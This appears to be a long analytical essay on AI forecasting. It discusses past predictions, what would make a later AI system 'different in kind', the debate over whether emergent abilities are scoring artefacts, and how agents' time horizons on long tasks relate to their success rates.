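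The narrower claim about pretraining held up better. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and a year later the AI Futures Project guessed, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had completed a substantially larger training run since. Developers had instead improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs could have predicted that size correctly and still badly misjudged how capable the models would become.

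Pessimism returned in 2025. GPT-5 was in line with the capability trend but disappointed the public, and in October the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that useful agents would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours describes this swing and admits that it published its own explanation of why timelines were lengthening just as opinion reversed.

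Metaculus forecasts also moved later. The median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, so AGI was still forecast to be a little over six years away. No forecast had failed, but forecasters evidently saw less progress towards AGI than they had expected, even as benchmark scores climbed.

### Limits that did not last

*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) argues that until about a decade ago, anyone could easily name simple mental tasks that people could do and AI could not. In 2010 the best image classifier got 28.2% of a standard test wrong, against 5.1% for a practised person. AI beat that person in 2015, and matched people at transcribing phone conversations by 2017. Winograd schemas, which ask what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big",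 took AI a little longer. The best entrants to a 2016 contest barely beat chance, but by 2022 a model had passed the human score on a harder version.

Confident predictions about what AI could never do have also held up poorly. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that GPT-4 could answer a question about this within a year.

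Karnofsky grants that developers may have tuned systems to particular tests, and that some tests were flawed. His examples are still a good reason to distrust claims that a current weakness is permanent. They are less useful for predicting when it will end, because the weakness in speech transcription lasted about seventeen years after its benchmark was launched, while the one in image recognition lasted five. They also concern perception and language, where a test can clearly show whether a system succeeds, so they don't show that AI will master judgement tasks as quickly.

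### How far to trust the record

Taylor finds that most of the predictions about 2025 in her list were too optimistic about AI, but warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. Steinhardt's contest avoids this problem because his group fixed the questions in advance. Its misses are still not independent, because a single model, Minerva, made the forecasts of Hypermind, Samotsvety and the superforecasters too low. Counting these as three failures would exaggerate the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI.

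Some targets also changed before the forecasts could be checked. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion, but the company removed the category in April, so nobody could score the answers. METR now measures time horizons on different tasks than it used for its 2025 projection.

Very few of the graded forecasts looked three to five years ahead, and those that have come due all covered years in which companies were rapidly increasing their spending on AI. They show how often people misjudged progress while spending and the supply of chips were growing fast, but they don't test how well anyone can predict what happens when that growth slows.

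## What would make a later system different in kind?

Schrittwieser's forecast about models matching experts in many industries was hard to grade because its wording was loose, and "qualitatively different" is even looser. People who use the phrase, or something like it, often mean different things. Aschenbrenner's preschooler and high-schooler differ in what they can do. Amodei's country of geniuses would matter mainly for its effect on the world, and Steinhardt was mainly worried about behaviour nobody could have extrapolated. The phrase has at least five senses, and a system can fit one without fitting the others.

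| Sense | The later system differs in kind if | It does not if |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It completes tasks at which the earlier system fails on any realistic budget | The earlier system completes them with more time, attempts or money |
| Mechanism | It solves the same problem by a different internal process | It runs the same process faster or on a larger scale |
| Role | People hand it whole projects, where they used to ask it questions | People still choose and check each step |
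| Effects | Some outcome in the world passes a level that the forecaster named beforehand | The outcome stays below that level |
| Unpredictability | Informed people who knew the earlier system did not foresee the ability | Their recorded forecasts included it |

The ability test needs a limit on how much computing the earlier system can use. A program that prints random characters will eventually print any proof, so with unlimited attempts no later system could do anything new. A fairer version gives the earlier system, say, a thousand times as much computing as the later one and requires it to identify which of its answers is correct. Many impressive gains would probably fail even this version. In Jones's experiments with Hex, extra computing during play could replace some of the training. Where that exchange holds, the better-trained player differs only in needing less computing during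 play to reach the same strength.

Two programs can also give the same answers but work differently. If one has stored the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and the other multiplies, you can tell them apart only by asking for something like 13 × 17 or by looking inside. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, describes a much larger difference between older, symbolic AI, where a programmer could follow each rule as the computer executed it, and neural networks, where no single part holds the ability to recognise a cat. A system may also imitate a mechanism it lacks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that people give models very long inputs because the models can't store new memories. A model used this way might pass a short memory test and still lose track of a project that runs for weeks.

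*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a scale of roles that runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to an agent that works on its own. The paper stresses that greater ability makes a role possible but doesn't determine whether people will use the system that way. A hospital, for example, might keep a very able model as a consultant for legal reasons. An evaluator can test the model separately from the hospital's rules by giving it a whole project and counting how often somebody has to step in.

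Effects depend even more on circumstances. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that generality alone does not transform a society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. An unchanged model could therefore pass an effects threshold because more firms adopted it. Governments probably care most about effects, but effects are the weakest evidence that the model itself is new.

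How unpredictable an advance is depends partly on what observers expected. Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark surprised almost everyone, although earlier models had solved some problems of the same type. But an ability that every earlier system lacked may surprise nobody if forecasters expected it years ahead.

### Sudden changes and differences in kind

Physics has examples of sudden jumps that don't make a system a different kind of thing, and of gradual changes that do, though people often take a jump as a sign of a change in kind. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reviews how large systems come to have properties that their parts lack, and argues that a discontinuity is not necessarily a qualitative difference.

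At normal pressure, water boils abruptly at 100 °C, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room. But water can also become ordinary steam without boiling. If one compresses it to more than 218 times atmospheric pressure, heats it beyond 374 °C, then releases the pressure and lets it cool to just above 100 °C, it turns into steam without any jump in density. McKenzie concludes that a liquid and a gas differ only quantitatively, mainly in density.

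Iron is the opposite case. Above about 770 °C, its atoms act as tiny magnets that point in all directions and cancel out. As the iron cools below that temperature, neighbouring atoms begin to line up. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the magnetisation *M* within a small region follows roughly

$M \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}$,

where β is a little over one third. *M* grows from zero without a jump, but the aligned atoms have a preferred direction, which the hot iron did not have at all. The order still begins at a definite temperature. McKenzie mentions other materials, including glasses, in which something new appears through a smooth crossover, without even that.

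Wetness complicates the boiling example. McKenzie also gives it as a property that liquid water has and a single molecule lacks, and water vapour isn't wet either. So whether liquid and gas differ in kind depends on the property being compared, and the same is true of two AI systems.

Suddenness and kind can combine in four ways.

| | Difference of degree | Difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | Speech transcription, where error rates fell over many years until they matched people's | Candidate: agents that go from tasks of a few minutes to whole projects through many small gains |
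| **Sudden** | o3's jump on FrontierMath, from about 2% to about 25% | Candidate: grokking, the late switch from memorising problems to solving new ones |

The o3 result is a difference of degree in the ability sense, because earlier models had solved a few problems from the same set. Someone who looked only at the problems that every earlier model had failed could argue that it is a difference in kind. Grokking is a candidate for a difference in kind in the mechanism sense. Of the four senses, suddenness is the hardest to establish, because a jump in a score can come from the scoring rule.

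### What Anderson's essay lends to the claim

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued against fellow physicists who thought that only the study of nature's basic laws was fundamental science. He accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that a scientist who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of the world from them. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but chemists still had to discover their own concepts, and Anderson held that the same is true at every level up to psychology and the social sciences.

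He illustrated this with a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen passes through the base by a quantum effect called tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second. A state of ammonia that stays the same over time is therefore an equal mixture of both pyramids, as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. Phosphorus trifluoride, which has heavier atoms, should also flip in theory, but Anderson wrote that nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules from living things, with about 40 atoms, all twist the same way and never flip. The same laws govern all three molecules, but the sugar has a lasting handedness and ammonia does not. Anderson called this "broken symmetry", and he explained magnets, crystals and superconductors in similar terms.

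This is a good reply to the claim that a bigger model can't be different in kind because it only does arithmetic with more parameters, since sugar is likewise only atoms. Havlík argues similarly that although each artificial neuron in a neural network does something simple and well understood, nobody can derive from this what the whole network will be able to do. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight (one of the network's parameters) by about one ten-billionth could affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. This sensitivity makes it hopeless to work out a network's answers from its starting weights, but it is less of an obstacle to predicting overall performance. The weather is also extremely sensitive to small changes, yet July in Paris is reliably warmer than January. Similarly, researchers can use scaling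 laws to predict a network's loss without tracing any of its weights.

The essay gives much less support to the claim that the systems of 2029 will be different in kind. Anderson compared a whole with its parts, while the forecasters compare one whole with a larger one. A lump of gold shines and a single atom does not, but doubling a lump that already shines just gives more gold. Today's models are already enormous assemblies of artificial neurons. We can't tell from Anderson's argument whether the next thousandfold increase in compute will be like going from an atom to a lump or from a lump to a larger lump. He also doubted there was any useful parallel between the simplest cases in physics and the "truly complex cultural and biological ones".

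Anderson also noted that physicists had every basic law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it. If new properties are that hard to work out from basic laws, a forecaster who relies on Anderson has little basis for saying which new abilities AI systems will have in three years.

Anderson ended with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. He followed it with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald said that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replied that they have more money.

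### The heap paradox

No exact sum of money makes a person rich, and philosophers have argued about puzzles like this since antiquity. In the best-known version, one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step ten million times seems to show that there are no heaps. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone concludes that a grain and a sand dune are the same kind of thing.

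McKenzie similarly asks how many gold atoms it takes before the metal is shiny. Some physicists hold that emergent properties can be properly defined only for an infinitely large system. That criterion is exact, but no real piece of gold meets it, because every piece is finite.

AI can change in kind even if no single release changes it in kind, just as grains added one at a time can become a heap even though no single grain makes the difference. Because the boundary is vague, evaluators can reasonably disagree about when the change happens. Suppose one evaluator says a model can carry a project when its 50% time horizon reaches a working week, and another says a working month. They will date the change about seven months apart if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than fourteen months apart if it doubles every seven months, without either being wrong. They can still agree that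 a model with a five-minute horizon is below both thresholds and one with a five-year horizon is above both.

Laws often have to set a cutoff where no natural one exists, as with the voting age. A forecaster can likewise choose a cutoff for calling an AI system different in kind, as long as nobody mistakes it for a finding about AI.

### How existing scales draw the line

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by performance and generality. Competent AI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, Expert AI as well as the 90th percentile, and Exceptional AI as well as the 99th, while Superhuman AI outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT at Emerging, the level below Competent. These levels distinguish systems by ability, comparing them with people rather than with an earlier AI. Morris and colleagues deliberately left out mechanism and deployment,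 and they cover role in a separate scale of autonomy.

Most of these thresholds mark differences of degree. A system that moves from the 89th percentile to the 90th becomes an Expert, but it may not do anything new. The top level is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because Morris and colleagues allow that it could include things no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale treats a system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality instead, which is more informative but adds boundaries that evaluators could dispute.

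The choice of people for the comparison matters too, because a model could easily beat the median adult at drafting contracts and still lose to the median lawyer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal from the same company, would test ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. Its human baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels used adults who already had the relevant skill.

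Hendrycks and colleagues also use the ability sense. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, each worth 10% of the total, and they gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. The total measures degree, while a difference in kind would appear in the separate scores. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A later model that could learn on the job and keep what it had learned would have an ability that both lacked, although its total might rise by less than 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia.

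They define other milestones separately. "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without human input, differs mainly in its role. "Replacement AI" differs in its effects, because it would do almost everything better and more cheaply than people and make human labour economically obsolete.

The OECD (2025) rates AI on nine human abilities, from language to robotics, with five levels for each. The levels describe what a system can do "accurately and consistently", so succeeding half the time is not enough. Level 5 is human-level, and in late 2024 the best systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. The scale distinguishes systems by ability, but *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build scenarios that also differ in the role AI plays. If progress slows, people still give AI clearly defined tasks and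 review its important decisions. If progress continues, they set broad directions and limits, and AI does professional work that would take a person a month. If progress accelerates, AI can revise its own strategic goals. Steady growth in the length of tasks AI can do could move it from the first role to the second without a sudden break.

AI companies set thresholds partly to decide when they must take more precautions. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Morris and colleagues describe, borrowed the idea of biosafety levels and tied dangerous abilities to specific safeguards. Anthropic has also used a threshold based on AI compressing two years of AI progress into one. This threshold belongs to the effects sense because it concerns the speed of research rather than a particular model ability. The threshold is a clear number, but checking whether it has been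 met requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. METR's range for the overall speed-up at Anthropic is 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would leave it unclear whether the company had crossed a threshold of two.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by both role and ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining it instead as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the profit test because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions.

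### Naming the test in advance

The claim that a later system will be "qualitatively different" is unfalsifiable unless the forecaster specifies a test in advance. Nearly every new model does something the last one didn't, so without a test, people can always call the change a qualitative difference or more of the same. Forecasters should therefore state which sense of the phrase they mean, which earlier system they are comparing against, the budget, the deadline and who will judge the result.

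For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of 2029 an AI system will be able to take a one-page brief and complete a research project that would take a specialist three months. To test the system's role, it would attempt twenty such projects without intervention, and independent specialists would have to accept at least ten of the results. To test ability as well, the forecaster could add that GPT-6 Astra, given a hundred times the later system's budget, will succeed at no more than one of the twenty. If Astra succeeded at ten, the later system would be cheaper, but its abilities would not be different in kind.

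Developers can train for a public test, so Burnell and colleagues want private questions and independent checks. The people who run a test may also change it later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises Levels of AGI because it has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is stricter. It calls for publishing a required rate of improvement, measured as capability gained per unit of resources, before each audit period. But it also allows fields to tighten their thresholds over time, so a forecaster would have to record which version a prediction refers to.

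The unpredictability sense needs a different procedure, because nobody can name an unforeseen ability in advance. A panel could list the abilities it expects by 2029, give each a probability and seal the list. Judges would then look for important abilities that the panel had left out or thought very unlikely. They would have to agree on what counts as important, which makes this the easiest of the five tests to dispute afterwards.

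## When an ability appears suddenly, has the model changed or only the score?

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that researchers can't watch every ability grow in smaller models first. If they could, a panel's sealed list would seldom miss an important one. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of scores against training compute, the score for such an ability stays near random guessing across a wide range of models and then rises well above it.

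The cases came from earlier experiments, many of which gave a model a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, was the first to clearly succeed, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, but some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

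A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-3's flat scores on Word in Context, a test of understanding words, would have wrongly predicted that Google's PaLM would fail too. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

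The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers build the model. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, began with a model whose loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

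$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{-a}$,

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. The model's chance of getting a single token right is then $p = e^{-\ell}$, which also rises smoothly. But suppose that the answer has *L* tokens and the grader gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

$P = p^{L} = e^{-L(N/c)^{-a}}$.

With *L* = 30, a rise in *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the score from about 4% to 74%. A grader who counted wrong tokens would see the average fall from 3 to 0.3.

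| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens in 30 | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 99.5% | 97% |

A small test exaggerates how suddenly an ability appears. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting each answer right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, even if it is much better than the model before it.

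Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, because one wrong digit can make the next one wrong too. The formula shows that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happened in the published cases.

The researchers first tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on longer answers jumped suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

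They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn several cases. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities previously reported there. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The 92% figure is weaker evidence that the scoring rules cause the jumps if most of the tasks use those two rules anyway. In a more direct test, LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

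Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps by changing how they scored networks. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted how many rebuilt pictures had an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

The paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The experiments support the paper's conclusion better than Schaeffer's claim. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

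Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose ordinary scores stayed flat. But they noted that many of their cases were classification tasks, where the answer can be a single letter and $p^L$ makes no difference. All-or-nothing scoring can still turn a small change in probability into a whole mark on one question, but the average over thousands of questions would jump only if many of them went from wrong to right at about the same model size.

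### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such thresholds by training more than 30 models from scratch. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, but were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and had nearly everything else in common. The researchers tested them on 12 sets of questions, and tested the three main models repeatedly during training.

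Du and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whether they were small models trained for a long time or large ones trained briefly. On eight of the twelve question sets, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

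The bend remained on MMLU and C-Eval when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer, which involves no all-or-nothing step. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, even with a score based on probability.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this need not mean that the models knew more. On a question with four options, the score is

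$\sum_{j=1}^{4} (y_j - q_j)^2$,

where $q_j$ is the probability given to option *j*, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that confidently picks one option at random gets 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75 each time, but it knows no more about the answers. Du and colleagues found that their models' Brier scores became better than 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

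A model that learns to answer with A, B, C or D gives more probability to the right letter without learning which letter is right. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, because its smooth improvement on the Brier score may partly reflect better-calibrated guessing, although we can't determine how much from the published curves alone. Havlík makes the related argument that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for mastery of the task. Researchers can probably find a smooth score for almost any task, but they also need to check that a better score means more skill.

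Du and colleagues reported the test with continuous scores only for the two exam sets, so the bend on the maths problems, which need several correct steps, could still come largely from the scoring. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer the abilities of another company's model.

### Copies of a model that end up different

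Most charts of emergence show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained up to 250 small models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights.

In the main task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs and the average score rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. Someone who followed a single random seed from size to size might see either a gradual rise or a sudden jump.

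Suppose researchers train many models at each of three sizes, and each model either learns the method and gets full marks or doesn't and scores zero. If 10% of the models learn it at the smallest size, 40% at the next and 80% at the largest, the average score rises smoothly and hides the fact that no individual model scored anything between zero and full marks.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also found a minimum size for the ability. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide they made it, and a successful group appeared abruptly with enough depth or width. Most runs at that size still failed, so a researcher who trained only one or two models could easily overestimate the minimum size.

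In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different answers. "The unicorn that can fly does sing" should become "Does the unicorn that can fly sing?", but a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb gives "Can the unicorn that fly does sing?" Models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. Two models with the same size and training data can therefore solve a problem in qualitatively different ways.

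The evidence from full language models is weaker. Training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took an existing model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layer with random weights 80 times and trained each version further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, the versions split into two groups, and the split was also visible in the loss. But the failing group mostly hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so the experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about learning history or physics. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

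*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary growth, changed abruptly at the same point. It presents this as evidence that the models had reorganised internally. One badly chosen score would not easily explain simultaneous changes in several measures. But word length and vocabulary describe a model's text, so they are only indirect evidence of what happened inside the model.

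### Which findings survive a change of metric

| Finding | With a graded or continuous score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's jump in arithmetic with longer answers | Disappears |
| LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks | Disappear, but the new score can improve without more knowledge |
| The flat stretch and later rise on MMLU | Remain, as a bend |
| The same pattern on school maths problems | Unsettled |
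| Runs that split into two groups | Remain, mostly in small models |

The arithmetic example, which did the most to make emergence famous, has held up worst. When continuous scores also bend, that is better evidence that the model has started to learn something it previously could not. The split between training runs is the clearest case of sudden change in individual models, although nobody has trained a frontier model enough times to see whether its runs split the same way.

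An all-or-nothing score is still valid. A user who needs the correct sum is no better off when the model gets one digit wrong instead of three. Forecasters should track per-digit accuracy for advance warning and whole-sum accuracy to see when the model becomes usable.

### Why loss is easier to predict than a skill

Researchers can often predict a model's pretraining loss well before they train it, but they can't tell from that prediction which questions the model will get right, partly because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that a network learns many small, separate skills. If it learns thousands of them, each abruptly but at different model sizes, the average loss can still fall smoothly. A model would be unable to do a task that needs several of these skills until it had learned the last one.

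The same three researchers and several others identified a second reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and, for each question, traced how the raw probability of the right answer was converted into the final score.

The first step is to compare the right answer with the other options on offer:

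$q_{\text{right}} = \dfrac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_j p_j}$,

where the sum runs over all the options. The second step gives a mark of 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a raw probability of 2% and each of the three wrong answers 1%. It gets the question right because its most probable choice is the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 4%, which improves its loss, but it gets the question wrong because it gives one tempting wrong answer 6%. To predict whether a model will get a question right, a forecaster has to predict the probability of every wrong answer as well as the right one.

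On one set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When that probability was compared with those of the other options, the share fell to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers. Fluctuations in those probabilities don't reliably cancel out over a whole test.

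This problem can occur without a sudden jump, because a score that wanders up and down is also hard to predict. The study also suggests that researchers might eventually fit a separate trend to each wrong answer, but the probabilities it found vary by several orders of magnitude, so that may not work.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models will start to beat chance on a task, using only models that can't yet do so. They found that training a weak model further on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning, makes the ability appear at a higher loss than it otherwise would. With more examples, the ability appears in even weaker models.

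They described a model's score as

$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - \ell,\ 0) + B$,

where ℓ is its pretraining loss, *B* is roughly the level of guessing, *E* is the loss at which improvement starts and *A* is how fast the score rises after that. They then let *E* depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$.

A program estimates the constants *k*, α and *C* from small models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. The forecaster then extends the curve down to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt, and so predicts when a larger model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

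On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of grammar), the predictions were within 0.1 of the true starting loss, and often much closer. In the best cases, the method worked when the ability was still up to a fourfold increase in compute away. But an error of 0.1 can be large. At the rate DeepMind's researchers found in 2022, reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.4 above its floor takes about four times as much compute, which is as far ahead as the method could predict at best.

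A fourfold increase in compute is also small for a multi-year forecast. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, training compute quadruples in about fourteen months and grows 32-fold in three years. Snell and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that larger models could already do, so they knew what the correct predictions were. The method needs a named task and examples of it, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. It would still be useful to a developer who wants to know whether the next model will have a particular dangerous skill.

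### Models trained with reinforcement learning

Recent progress has depended heavily on RL, but most of these experiments studied pretraining. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats reasoning models separately and links their success at multi-step tasks to RL and to search while answering. It describes a shift from following procedures to planning strategically. This plausibly describes how the models behave, but showing whether the shift is sudden would take controlled runs like those of Zhao and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed.

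RL might turn smooth progress in the base model into a real jump in ability. When training rewards only a correct final answer, the model learns little until some of its attempts succeed. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at a problem whose answer needs 30 correct tokens. If it has a 0.80 chance of getting each token right, the $p^L$ formula gives about an 8% chance of at least one success. At 0.90, the chance is 94%. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore determine whether the model learns anything from RL on that problem. Developers can soften this threshold by rewarding partial answers or starting with easier problems, so the jump may not appear in practice.

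RL also weakens the link between loss and skill. Du and colleagues could treat models with the same pretraining loss as roughly equal because they had trained them all the same way, and they warned that they had not tested other training algorithms. Wei and colleagues had already cited a 2022 case in which fine-tuning and RL from human ratings made a 1.3-billion-parameter model more useful to raters than much larger ones. Even an exact forecast of a 2029 model's pretraining loss will therefore leave out much of what determines its skills.

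## How can steady improvement have effects of a different kind?

A model's accuracy on each digit of a sum can rise smoothly while the model goes from useless to useful for someone who needs the whole answer right. Similar thresholds exist outside tests, so steady progress can change what people do with AI even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly. Four such thresholds come from the length of tasks, the parts of a job that machines can't do, the price of human work, and the ease of copying software. AI that speeds up AI research could add a fifth.

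### Getting through a long task

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of why agents fail at long tasks. An agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$,

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, and a 3% chance of finishing the week. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

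$T_p = T_{50} \times \dfrac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$,

so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

Under this rule, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes a 40-hour project about 10% of the time, and one with a 263-hour horizon completes it 90% of the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the second agent arrives sixteen months after the first. In that time, a manager would go from hardly ever being able to leave such a project to an agent to nearly always being able to, even though the horizon grew at the same rate throughout.

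METR's measurements don't fit the rule very well. Ord worked from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. tdo lists METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder lists those for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
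| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At most about 0.25 |

Each ratio is noisy, but all are below 0.32, and so is the ratio of about one fifth that Kwa and colleagues found across models.

In OpenAI's more recent internal figures, agents did better on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. Under a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks, so they should have completed about 21% of the four-to-eight-hour ones, but they completed 35%. In March, they completed 13% of the longer tasks, compared with the 5% expected under a constant rate.

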